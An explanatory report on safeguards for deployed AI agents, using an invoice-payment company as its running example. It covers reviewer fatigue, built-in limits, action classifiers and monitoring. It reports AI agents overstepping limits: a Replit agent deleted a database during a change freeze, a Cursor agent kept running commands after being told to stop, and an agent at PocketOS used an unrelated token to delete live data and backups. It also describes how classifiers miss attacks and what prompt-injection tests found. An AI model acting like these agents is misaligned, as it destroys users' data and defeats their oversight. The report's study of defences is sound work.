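Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from approving many requests that are nearly all harmless. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes it among the company's own users. The best evidence from ordinary work comes from *Habituation at the Gate* by Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), who studied 400 people reviewing code that agents had submitted to open-source projects. The reviewers' approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, and their comments on the code fell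 by 22%. Over the same months, the approval rate for human-written code in the same projects fell.

Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, but there are others. The agents received updates during the period, so their code may have deserved more approvals, and a reviewer with good reason to trust an agent may comment less. The study does not measure how many faults the reviewers missed, which would require knowing in advance which actions are bad.

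### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

In an experiment published in August 2026, Anthropic tested whether people would approve a dangerous command when an AI agent asked for permission to run it. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 testers for what they understood to be a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous commands never ran. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its action classifier, an automated check that allows or blocks each action an agent proposes.

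The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only six that the classifier had allowed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

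Together, people and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone. People caught six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. At the testers' overall rate of 13.6%, they would have caught about 16. The commands that the classifier missed seem to have been hard for people to catch as well, so a company cannot assume that two controls fail independently.

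Testers also stopped a smaller share of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level. Part of this decline might not be due to falling attention, because people who get through 50 prompts may be the ones who click fastest. In its account, Anthropic does not mention whether the vendor randomized the position of the dangerous prompt.

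The main reason for caution is that Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the result to explain why it was making the classifier the default. The testers also worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, so they had little to lose. That may have made them careless, although knowing they were being evaluated could have made them more careful. The experiment also counts only dangerous commands, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for the classifier here.

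Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. This agrees with the experiment but is weaker evidence, because users choose their own mode and may use different modes for different work.

Experiments by independent researchers found higher catch rates.

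| Experiment | What people had to stop | How common it was | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A clearly dangerous command | One in a whole session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, plain prompt | Requests that broke the user's instructions | 6 of 12 | 45% |
| Hossain and colleagues, best screen | The same | 6 of 12 | 75.8% |
| Yan, approval of every action | Actions beyond the task | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |

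The frequency of bad requests, shown in the third column, probably explains much of this. People who meet a bad request every second or third time keep looking for the next one. Bad requests are rare in practice, and with one error in 1,000 payments, the invoice clerk's situation is much closer to that of Anthropic's testers than to that of Yan's participants. But the clerk has ten minutes for each payment, whereas Yan's participants spent about eight seconds on each action. None of these experiments reproduces the clerk's job, so 13.6% is a warning about what can happen rather than a prediction of how the clerk would perform.

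### What the catch rate means for the invoice company

With 40 reviews a day and errors spread evenly, one wrong payment reaches the reviewer every 25 working days, or ten a year. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of these errors stops one about every 184 working days, compared with about every 31 for a reviewer who catches 80%. Review costs the company €67,000 a year in either case, or about €49,000 per error stopped at the lower catch rate and €8,400 at the higher.

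If the company loses a fifth of each wrong payment, as assumed earlier, a review with an 80% catch rate pays for itself on payments above about €42,000. At a 13.6% catch rate, that threshold rises to about €245,000. If errors come in clusters, the reviewer may see none for a year and then several in one morning, and catching one could expose the rest.

### Fewer and larger decisions

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone does not prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless and even a perfect reviewer would approve most of them. A comparison with plans is more informative, since users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks but only 3% of single permission requests.

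A plan needs review less often, covers more and describes its purpose in words the user can judge. This suggests a company should ask its reviewers fewer, larger questions. The invoice company could group large payments by supplier, so that three €60,000 invoices become one decision about €180,000. The clerk would make fewer decisions and would see a pattern that is hidden when each payment is reviewed separately.

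Users may reject a plan because another approach seems neater, so the 39% does not measure the share of dangers that people catch. In the *Plan-Then-Execute (2025)* experiment, 248 people supervised agents on everyday tasks such as booking flights, and plans that merely seemed plausible easily misled them. A good plan can also end in a bad step, as happened with the auditor's file. Reviewing the plan is the right way to check what the agent is trying to do, but the few irreversible steps still need separate approval.

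### Testing and relieving the reviewer

The company can measure its own catch rate by repeating Anthropic's experiment on a small scale with planted errors. Real errors are too rare to give a precise estimate. With ten a year, an 80% catch rate would have a margin of error of roughly 25 percentage points either way, and the company would not know about the errors nobody found. If it planted one false invoice a day among the 40 real ones, it would have 250 results after a year and a margin of about five points. The extra reviews would cost less than €1,700.

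The payment system must block any planted payment that a clerk approves. The planted errors should also resemble the ones the company fears, since a clerk who spots every misplaced decimal point may still miss a forged letterhead. Regular planting might keep clerks alert, because about one payment in 40 would then be wrong instead of one in 1,000. None of the experiments above tested this effect.

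Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers, training them to notice fatigue and giving them work that keeps up their skills. At the invoice company, four clerks could each review ten payments and process some invoices by hand for the rest of the day. The drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment gives some support to shorter sessions. But each clerk would see a real error only once in 100 working days, and would know each supplier less well.

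Yu and colleagues also favour rotation and a second look whenever a reviewer has approved a long run of changes, but they tested neither. The second look suits code review, where people approve fewer than half of the changes. It would be of very little use to the invoice company, because 500 correct payments in a row are more likely than not even when the clerk checks every one properly.

A second reviewer helps if the two reviewers work separately. Two people who each catch 13.6%, independently, would together catch about 25%, and two who each catch 80% would catch 96%. In practice, they will tend to miss the same things, as the testers and the classifier did, and a reviewer who sees a colleague's approval may rely on it. Article 14 of the AI Act requires at least two competent people to separately verify a match from a remote biometric identification system before a deployer acts on it,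 with some exceptions for policing and border control. The invoice company would have to double its review budget to do the same for every large payment, so it might reserve the second reviewer for the very largest.

### The reviewer as the person to blame

Suppose a clerk approves a wrong payment of €90,000 after 300 correct ones. The log contains the clerk's name, the time and a click on "approve". The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a moral crumple zone, because the nearest human takes the blame for a system they had little control over, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs an impact. The legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* that lawmakers often require a human without deciding what that person is for, and that one of the person's roles may turn out to be carrying the liability.

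The catch rates make this objection stronger. If the clerk's colleagues would stop 13.6% of such payments, about six in seven of them would have approved this one too. The error then reflects the job much more than the clerk. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, observe that regulation holds people responsible on the assumption that they know the risks and can control them, and that autonomous AI weakens both their knowledge and their control. They are writing about companies, but the point applies more strongly to a clerk with ten minutes and one screen, who knows and controls far less than the employer.

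Baum and colleagues partly answer this by separating having to explain a harm from deserving blame for it. Whoever sets an agent's limits owes an explanation when harm follows, even if they did nothing wrong. They deserve blame only if they can neither justify nor excuse what happened. In the invoice company, the first questions would then go to the manager who set the threshold, the number of reviews per day and the contents of the screen. Planted errors help here too, because a manager who knew from them that clerks were catching one error in seven would struggle to explain why nothing was changed.

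### Why keep review that catches little

Even a poor reviewer is worth paying for when the sums are large enough. On a payment of €2 million, with the same error rate of 1 in 1,000 and the same loss of a fifth of the payment, a reviewer who catches 13.6% of errors saves €54 on average, and the review costs €6.67. The objection about blame does not change that arithmetic, but the company should be honest with the clerk and the board about how much the review can achieve.

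People also know things that an automated check does not. In the invoice company, a clerk may remember that a supplier's owner died last month or that the warehouse sent the goods back, and these facts may not be in the agent's records. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that users' idea of a correct result was often subjective and shifted as the agent worked, and they expect human review to remain important even as models improve.

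Most of the evidence against human review comes from long series of small approvals. There is much less evidence against it when a competent person has time to study a few decisions. Anthropic makes a similar distinction. Its classifier is the default for most individual and team subscribers, but the company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

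## Safety by design: limits built in before an agent runs

Safety by design means limiting what an agent can do, and how much harm it can cause, before it runs. Reviewers then have to catch only the bad actions that the agent is able to carry out. If the invoice agent's account has no permission to change bank details, an attempt to change them fails whether or not anyone is watching.

Security by design instead aims to build a system that withstands attackers. An invoice agent that no outsider can hijack may still pay a supplier twice by mistake. Privacy by design, which the GDPR requires under the name "data protection by design", limits how a system collects and exposes personal data. An agent that never sees personal data can still send €80,000 to the wrong company. Narrow permissions help with all of these aims, which makes the terms easy to confuse.

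Training a model to behave well also differs from building in limits, because training makes bad actions less likely but leaves them possible. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with six tools that could each do the job, three with narrow access and three with broad access. To answer a question about a calendar, for example, an agent could use a tool that only reads the calendar or one that opens the whole workspace, including emails. Six of the models used a needlessly broad tool in more than 30% of tasks.

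The best models chose an overly broad tool less than 10% of the time, mostly after another tool had failed. GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool immediately in 5 tasks, after trying one narrow tool in 13 and after trying two in 35, although the failures were only temporary faults such as connection errors. Written instructions were of limited help once tools began to fail. Extra training reduced the problem substantially, and newer models may do better anyway, but a company that removes the broad tools does not have to rely on the model's choice. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) points out that limits enforced outside the model hold whatever the model does.

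### Remove, guard, warn

Engineers who design machines first try to remove a hazard, then to guard against it, and only then to warn people about it. ISO 12100, the international standard for machine safety, follows this order. A machine without a blade cannot cut anyone, and a guard over a blade works as long as it stays in place. A warning label works only if the operator reads it and acts on it.

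The same ranking applies to software. Suppose the bank changes the format of its confirmations, and the invoice agent can no longer detect that a payment has gone through. It pays the same €3,000 invoice every minute, or €1.44 million over an eight-hour day. Each payment matches a real order and is far below the €50,000 threshold, so no reviewer sees it.

A ledger that accepts each invoice number only once removes the hazard of duplicate payments, because the second payment fails. A monthly cap for each supplier is a guard. If the supplier usually receives €30,000 a month and the cap is €45,000, the agent pays a €3,000 invoice 15 times before the cap stops it, and 14 of those payments, worth €42,000, are duplicates. An instruction never to pay twice is a warning, and it fails here because the agent has no sign that it has already paid.

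Supervision ranks below design because it depends on someone noticing a problem in time. Reid and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026*'s finding that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents fail. In its summary of IMDA's framework, the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) describes limits on an agent's tools, permissions and surroundings as the primary defence.

The five countries' cyber security agencies take a similar view in their joint guidance, which the AI company TinyFish quotes as "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". The agencies still want human approval for high-impact actions, according to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*. Under this approach, a company would start with design limits and then use human review to address the harm those limits leave possible.

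### Narrowing what the agent can reach

Least privilege means giving an account only the access its task needs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes five levels at which a company can apply it to an agent.

| Level | In the invoice company |
|---|---|
| Which tools the agent can see | It has no tool for changing bank details |
| Whether this step needs the tool | The payment tool works only once an invoice has matched an order |
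| The details of the action | Money goes only to the account on file, up to the amount of the order |
| How much data comes back | The agent sees one supplier's record, not the whole database |
| What it can pass to other agents | A helper agent that reads scanned invoices cannot pay them |

The limit on payment details is probably the most valuable of these, since it stops a transfer to a fraudster even if a forged invoice has fooled the agent. It works only if the account and the order are correct. Setting such limits requires someone to work out in advance what the agent will need. Developers are tempted to skip this step and grant broad access, because much of an agent's value comes from its flexibility. *Authorization Architectures* therefore recommends judging such limits by how often they block legitimate work and how much delay they add, as well as by the attacks they prevent.

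An agent also needs its own account and credentials. If it uses a finance manager's login, it gets all of the manager's permissions. With a separate account, the bank can reject a transfer from the agent that it would accept from the manager, and the company can cut off the agent without locking out staff. The drawback is that the company has more accounts to manage and keys to renew.

An isolated environment, or sandbox, is all or part of a machine, with no connection to systems the agent doesn't need. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, a permission setting determines whether an action needs approval, while isolation determines what the action can reach once it runs. The invoice company could open emailed attachments in an environment without a network connection, so that a harmful file couldn't reach other systems. Upkeep is the main drawback. Anthropic notes that each new capability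 needs configuring and that anything requiring network access breaks the isolation.

### Caps, divided duties and delays

Spending limits cap a loss, and rate limits slow it down. The invoice agent normally makes 250 payments an hour. A fault that made it send one every second would raise that to 3,600, but a limit of 300 would keep it close to its usual pace. Such limits also block legitimate payments when invoices pile up at the end of a quarter, so someone must have the authority to raise them. Price limits work similarly. In the shop experiment that Gardhouse and colleagues describe, a till that rejected prices below cost would have prevented the loss on metal cubes.

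Under separation of duties, nobody who can add a supplier can also pay it. With agents, this control can fail without anyone breaking a rule. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) studies how permissions spread across several agents may combine. If one agent adds suppliers and another pays whichever suppliers are on the list, together they can pay an invented company, though neither could do so alone. Copies of the same model also tend to make the same mistakes. Giving one of the two duties to a person or a fixed program is safer, though somewhat slower.

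Staging delays an action's effect. The invoice agent could add payments to a list all day, and a clerk could remove any of them before the bank sends them at 5 p.m. Suppliers would wait a few hours longer for their money, which hardly matters if the company pays on time.

Backups help only if the agent cannot delete them. The invoice company could keep a daily copy of its ledger with another provider, under a login that no agent has. It would pay for storage and for practising the recovery. The company could use the copy to restore its records, but not to recover lost money.

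### Prohibitions and stop switches

A hard prohibition is a ban that neither the agent nor its user can lift during a task. A ban that exists only in the agent's instructions is much weaker. In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was using an agent from the software company Replit when it deleted a database during a declared freeze on all changes. Fortune (2025), drawing on Lemkin's posts, reports that the agent had explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. Removing the agent's permission to write to the database would have enforced the freeze.

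A stop switch has the same weakness if it only sends the agent a message. Jer Crane, a software founder, recounts that in December 2025 a user of the coding tool Cursor typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the instruction but ran more commands. The invoice company's switch should cancel the agent's credentials at the bank, which works whatever the agent does next. This stops every payment, including legitimate ones, so staff need a way to pay urgent invoices by hand.

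### Nine seconds at PocketOS

Crane's company, PocketOS, makes booking and payment software for car rental firms. In April 2026, an agent deleted PocketOS's live database. According to Crane in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6. It encountered a credential mismatch during a routine task in a test environment and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data.

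The agent looked for an access token, a kind of password for software, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it also allowed deletion. A single request deleted the database, along with the backups in the same volume, in nine seconds.

The next morning, rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy and rebuilt later bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an AI-generated summary, describes a 30-hour outage. But in Crane's account, 30 hours had passed and Railway still could not say whether it could recover the data, while the rental firms were by then working again with large gaps in their data. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes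 company's entire database*, reports that the data was later restored, according to both companies.

Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives Railway's version in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He and Crane agree about the deletion but disagree about the token. Crane writes that every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, limited to a workspace, a project or an environment, but admits that the setup steps did not make the choice obvious. Both companies have reputations to protect. Even in Railway's version, the ordinary tokens do not seem to have been limited by type of action, so a token for managing the live service's domains might still have been able to delete its data.

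| Measure | Situation at PocketOS | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules against destructive commands | In place | The agent broke them |
| A token that can only manage domains | Missing | The deletion would have failed |
| An environment without usable tokens | Missing | The agent would have had no access to Railway |
| A 48-hour delay before deletion | Only for deletions through Railway's website | PocketOS could have undone the deletion |
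| A recent backup elsewhere | Railway held one, but PocketOS did not know it could be recovered | Recovery could have begun at once |
| A stop switch | Not mentioned in either account | Nine seconds is too short to use it |

A token limited to domains, or an environment without any token, would have prevented the deletion. The delay would only have made it reversible, but it is the more dependable measure because it also covers causes nobody thought of, including human error. Railway's documentation warned that deletion through its programming interface was permanent. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a support thread about a volume deleted eleven days earlier, a Railway employee quotes this warning to a customer who had lost data. After the PocketOS case, the company replaced the warning with a safeguard. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announces that such deletions now take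 effect only after 48 hours.

Only Railway, not PocketOS, could have added that delay. The measure most fully under PocketOS's control was keeping a recent backup with another company. Before giving an agent access, a deployer can ask its vendors which actions they can undo and for how long.

### Checking each action automatically

Fixed limits work when someone can name the forbidden action in advance. That is fairly easy for an agent that pays invoices, but harder for one that writes software, because the same command might delete a scratch file or a customer database. An action classifier judges each action in its context. Claude Code has one in its auto mode, now the default for most interactive sessions on every plan. It handles a proposed action in three steps.

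1. Fixed rules set by the company or the user come first. A rule that denies an action blocks it outright.
2. Reading files and editing files in the project folder go ahead without a check, with a few exceptions.
3. The classifier, a second AI model, judges nearly everything else, including most commands and network requests.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the web pages it has read. Anthropic removes these so that neither the agent's arguments nor hostile text in a document can influence the classifier's decisions. By default, the classifier blocks mass deletion in cloud storage, releases to live systems, new access rights and transfers of sensitive data to outsiders. A user can lift many of these blocks by naming the exact action, but a vague request to tidy up does not count as permission to delete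 a specific item.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and usually looks for a safer way to proceed. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user has to approve actions again. If no user is available, the blocked action doesn't run, but the agent continues with other work. Anthropic warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety".

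The classifier works in two passes. A quick pass blocks anything doubtful, and a slower one rechecks those blocks. On 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic's own employees, the slower pass cut wrongful blocks from 8.5% to 0.4%. But among 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, it raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true rate after both passes could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to.

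Later tests gave better results. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, for example, the classifier blocked 89% of dangerous commands. Among flagged sessions, serious unrequested harm appeared in 6.3% with manual approval and 2.4% with auto mode, but this comparison is harder to interpret. Anthropic had a model grade each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

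The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If Anthropic's systems flagged auto mode sessions more than 2.6 times as often, auto mode would have had a higher overall rate of serious harm despite its lower percentage. Anthropic does not report how often its systems flagged each kind of session.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company working with Anthropic, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. It shared the successful attacks with Anthropic, which used them to strengthen its classifier. Apollo then tested the new version with attacks Anthropic had not seen. The new version caught about half of the unseen attacks that the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. The miss rate across seen and unseen attacks fell from 12% to 7%, so the rate for unseen attacks alone may be higher. Anthropic says the attacks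 were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so the 7% figure does not estimate the miss rate in everyday use.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test whether hidden instructions in documents and web pages could take over an agent. In auto mode, none of the 720 attempts against each of the three Claude models succeeded. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Claude models without auto mode, so the test provides very little evidence about the classifier's effect. OpenAI's comparable check had a clearer effect, cutting the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19% to 5.8%, and OpenAI has since released a new version.

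A classifier like this would help the invoice company less. It would receive the instruction to pay invoices and a proposed payment of €6,200, but not the invoice, so it could not detect that the right amount was €2,600. It might catch an attempt to change bank details, but denying the agent permission to change them would prevent that anyway. If it wrongly blocked 0.4% of payments, the company would have eight more payments to sort out each day. Classifiers are more useful for agents whose work is too varied for fixed limits.

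### Why teams of agents check less

A company might hope that several agents would catch each other's mistakes. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, made up of a manager and eight programmers that all ran the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient.

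No program could both catch 95% of sepsis cases and stay within the cost limit. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27 at $4,000 each. With $500 for each of the other 73, the average cost would be at least $1,445 per patient. The agents had to decide how many missed cases to accept to save money.

Teams of agents caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than a single agent did with all five Claude models, but the size of the gap varied. It was 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, about 35 points with two other models, and only 1 and 5 points with the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A company therefore cannot infer how a team will behave from a test of one agent, or from the same team's results on another task.

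The main cause in the sepsis task seems to have been diffusion of responsibility. Each agent kept to its own part of the program. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, to discover that it missed patients, and to try to fix the problem once they had found it. Across all models, single agents scored 24 points above teams, but the difference shrank to 4 points once the analysis accounted for these three behaviours. The explanation fitted the news task less well. A Claude model also classified the behaviours, and the study covers only Anthropic's models.

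Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when their instructions stressed safety. A group chat helped only some models. Naming one agent as safety lead, with the power to change any part of the program, raised the sepsis score by 26 points over the ordinary team. A written safety specification raised it by 15 points, and using both raised it by 32.

In the invoice company, one agent might read invoices, another match them to orders and a third pay them. If the same invoice arrived twice under different numbers, each agent could do its part correctly and the company could still pay twice. Following Srinivasan and colleagues, the company could make one agent responsible for comparing the day's payments with the orders. Letting that agent change everything would conflict with least privilege, so it should only be able to hold the 5 p.m. list. It would still be a model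 following instructions, so the caps and the ledger's checks should stay in place.

### Objections to built-in limits

People misconfigure limits, as the token at PocketOS shows, and they also loosen them. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point switched off permission prompts or told the program to stop asking about commands. A company's own rules can have gaps as well. Anthropic explains that in auto mode, a developer's personal exception can override a company's "soft" prohibition but not a "hard" one. If a company puts a ban on the soft list by mistake, developers can override it. Rules that recognise a command by its opening words can miss the same command written differently.

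This is a reason to test limits rather than abandon them. A tester at the invoice company could use the agent's account and dummy records to try to change a bank detail, exceed a supplier's cap and delete a backup. Ten such tests a month, at ten minutes each, take 20 hours a year and cost about €800 at the reviewer's rate. Human review needs testing too. Planted errors take a year to give a precise catch rate, whereas a single attempt can show that the agent lacks a permission.

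Limits can also remove what makes an agent useful. This is a serious drawback for a coding agent, which often needs a tool nobody foresaw, but a small one for the invoice agent, whose task is narrow. Limits can save money by making some reviews unnecessary. If payments can go only to accounts on file, the company might lose a tenth of each wrong payment instead of a fifth. If reviewers catch two thirds of errors, review would then pay for itself only on payments above about €100,000, up from about €50,000.

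Stop switches do come too late for irreversible acts, as in the nine-second incident at PocketOS. A switch helps only if staff can notice the fault and use the switch before the action takes effect. If the invoice agent goes wrong at 1 p.m. and a clerk notices at 3 p.m., about 500 payments have already left the company's account. With the 5 p.m. list, none have left, and the clerk can cancel them all. If an action takes effect at once and nobody can undo it, the company has to bar the agent from taking it or have a person approve it first.

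## Monitoring agents for drift and abuse

Limits built in before an agent runs stop only what someone thought to forbid. The invoice agent can respect every cap and permission and still make more mistakes in October than it did in May, or use its ordinary access to help a fraudster. Monitoring lets the company detect these problems, usually after some payments have already gone wrong, so a good monitoring system keeps the number of those payments small.

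### Where drift comes from

Drift is a change over time in an agent's behaviour or error rate compared with what the company approved. It has five main sources. An inexpensive way to help tell them apart is to keep a few thousand old invoices with known correct answers and rerun them through the agent with payments disabled.

| Source | In the invoice company | Old invoices, run again |
|---|---|---|
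| Changed inputs | A supplier adopts a new invoice layout | Still right |
| A changed world | The sales tax rate rises, but the agent expects the old one | Still right |
| A model update | The vendor installs a model that misreads decimal commas | Some now wrong |
| Changed tools or instructions | A manager tells the agent to pay early and earn discounts | Some now wrong |
| Accumulated memory | The agent has noted that one supplier's duplicate invoices are instalments | Some wrong until someone clears the memory |

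Memory is the easiest source of drift to overlook, because it can change an agent's behaviour even when neither the vendor nor the company has changed anything. Reed and colleagues use the term "runtime behavioural drift" for a shift that builds up through an agent's own interactions.

Reid and colleagues describe a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several AI developers share files and a group chat. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When o3 asked another agent to find the list, that agent created an empty file with a fitting name, and the others took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for it for four days, although people repeatedly told them there was no list.

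Those models are long out of date, but any agents that share a folder could have the same problem. Reid and colleagues recommend recording who created each shared item and on what evidence, and regularly checking stored facts against an outside source. The invoice company could compare the agent's notes on its suppliers with the contracts every few months.

### Three kinds of abuse

Abuse is using an agent for purposes its owner has not allowed. In insider misuse, an employee with a valid login asks the agent for something improper, such as a colleague's expense claims. In customer manipulation, an outsider manipulates the agent through a channel open to everyone. A customer might talk a service agent into an undeserved refund, or a supplier might add a note to an invoice claiming a manager agreed to a higher price. In a takeover, an attacker gains control of the agent or of an account staff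 use to instruct it.

Drift shows up in averages, but these can miss abuse that consists of a single payment. If the company checks 100 of its 2,000 daily payments at random, it has a 5% chance of seeing any particular one. To catch abuse, it therefore needs automatic rules applied to every action, such as an alert when an employee's requests suddenly involve records they have never needed before.

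In October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance with the help of the company's own AI. According to Binance's account, summarised by Muncaster (2026) in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, the attackers used one engineer's compromised computer to get into an internal AI tool on 20 October, then used the tool to compromise two colleagues' computers. They took the money on 29 October. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the AI tool was the only novelty, and that every other step was conventional and needed no AI.

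The tool may not count as an agent in the sense used here, and it is unclear how much harder the theft would have been without it. Still, an alert on 20 October, with someone to act on it, would have left nine days to respond. The attackers worked from an engineer's own machine, so a log of who used the tool would probably have shown a legitimate user. A sudden change in that user's activity would have had to trigger the alert.

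Binance had also noticed an earlier intrusion in June, when it detected an anomaly on the computer of one of the two colleagues. It replaced the machine and changed the credentials. This dealt with the intrusion, but the attackers had already learned what this engineer and others worked on, and in October they compromised the same engineer again. Binance has since rebuilt the AI tool and its access controls and improved its automated detection of unusual behaviour.

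### Inventory, logs and a baseline

Monitoring starts with a list of the company's agents, showing each one's model version, tools, permissions and named owner. This list can be hard to compile. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report by the US standards agency NIST, draws on 87 papers and three workshops with government staff and about 200 outside experts. One complaint it records is that companies do not know who is using which systems, since some employees put work queries into personal accounts. A list based on purchase records would miss these accounts.

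Logs should also allow someone to reconstruct an action. For a payment of €6,200, the log should identify the invoice, the order, the versions of the model and its instructions, any notes the agent read from its memory, the permission check, the bank's reply and the person who approved the payment, if anyone did. *AGL-1* (Sure, 2026), a proposed design for governing company AI, gives the example of a customer-support agent that follows an outdated policy or a note that another team left in its memory. Without a record of which policy version or note the agent used, an investigator might wrongly blame the model.

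The agent's own explanation is a poor substitute for a log. Reed and colleagues point out that a language model asked for its reasons will give a plausible account that may not be true. When several agents work together, the log has to show what each passed to the next, and Reid and colleagues want every running copy of an agent, not just every type, to have its own identity. Even a complete log may not identify a single culprit when the harm came from many steps that were each reasonable. If a vendor holds part of the record, the company needs a contractual right to it.

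A baseline describes normal behaviour at the time of approval. For the invoice agent, it would include the error rate, the number of payments per supplier, and the share of invoices that the agent passes to a person. Rao and colleagues report that workshop participants questioned whether companies had set baselines at all. The participants also warned of the streetlight effect, the habit of looking where data are easy to get. For example, a company may track its agent's speed and running costs closely without knowing how often the agent pays the wrong amount.

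Accuracy is harder to track because someone has to establish the right answer. Complaints are a biased guide because an underpaid supplier will call within days, while an overpaid one may keep quiet. To measure the error rate, the company has to have people check a random sample of payments.

### How many payments to check

Suppose the invoice agent's error rate triples from 0.1% to 0.3%, or from two wrong payments a day to six. Suppose also that clerks check 100 random payments a day and, for now, that they catch every error in them. After 30 working days they will have checked 3,000 payments and found an average of 9 errors, compared with 3 if the agent had not drifted.

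The actual count varies by chance. If errors are independent, it approximately follows the Poisson distribution, in which the probability of exactly *k* errors when the average is *m* is *m*^*k* × *e*^(−*m*) / *k*!. The probability of 7 or more errors is 3% when the average is 3, and 79% when it is 9. A company that raises the alarm at 7 or more errors would have a false alarm about once in three and a half years, and would detect the tripled rate within the 30 days in about four cases out of five. By the end of the 30 days, about 120 extra payments have gone wrong.

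An alarm at 5 errors would raise the detection rate to 95%, but would cause about three false alarms every two years. More checks improve both figures. The table uses the same 30-day period, with alarm thresholds that produce false alarms in 2% to 3% of periods. As before, each check takes ten minutes of a clerk's time at €40 an hour.

| Checks a day | Errors expected without / with drift | Alarm at | Chance of detection | Cost a year |
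|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.6 / 1.8 | 3 | 27% | €33,000 |
| 50 | 1.5 / 4.5 | 5 | 47% | €83,000 |
| 100 | 3 / 9 | 7 | 79% | €167,000 |
| 200 | 6 / 18 | 12 | 95% | €333,000 |

The company could also use the larger sample to get an answer sooner. At 200 checks a day, it reaches 3,000 in 15 days, when only 60 extra payments have gone wrong. The additional 100 checks a day cost €167,000 a year, or about €2,800 for each wrong payment avoided if such a drift happens once a year. Since the company loses a fifth of the value of each wrong payment, the extra checks pay for themselves only if these payments average about €14,000 or more.

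These figures are somewhat optimistic. If clerks catch only two thirds of errors, they will find 6 on average instead of 9, and the chance of reaching the alarm falls from 79% to 39%. It falls just as far if the drift begins halfway through the period. The company should therefore use a rolling total instead of resetting the count every 30 days, even though this will cause some more false alarms.

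Sudden failures are much easier to catch than slow ones. If the agent misreads a common new layout and makes 250 wrong payments in a day, about a dozen will be in that day's sample. A small, steady rise in errors is the more expensive problem, and the cheapest way to handle it is to check more payments when there is reason to expect a rise. After a known change, 500 checks a day for six days would give the same 79% chance of detection for €20,000, and only 24 extra payments would go wrong.

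### Who must respond, and who may suspend

Monitoring for drift and abuse helps only if someone is responsible for responding to alerts. Participants in the NIST workshops said that it was often unclear what a company planned to do once it found an anomaly. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) presents open research questions from 30 experts who met in Valencia in March 2026, including who monitors drift and who may suspend an agent. A company can settle these questions for itself by putting in writing who is responsible, who their deputy is and how quickly they must respond.

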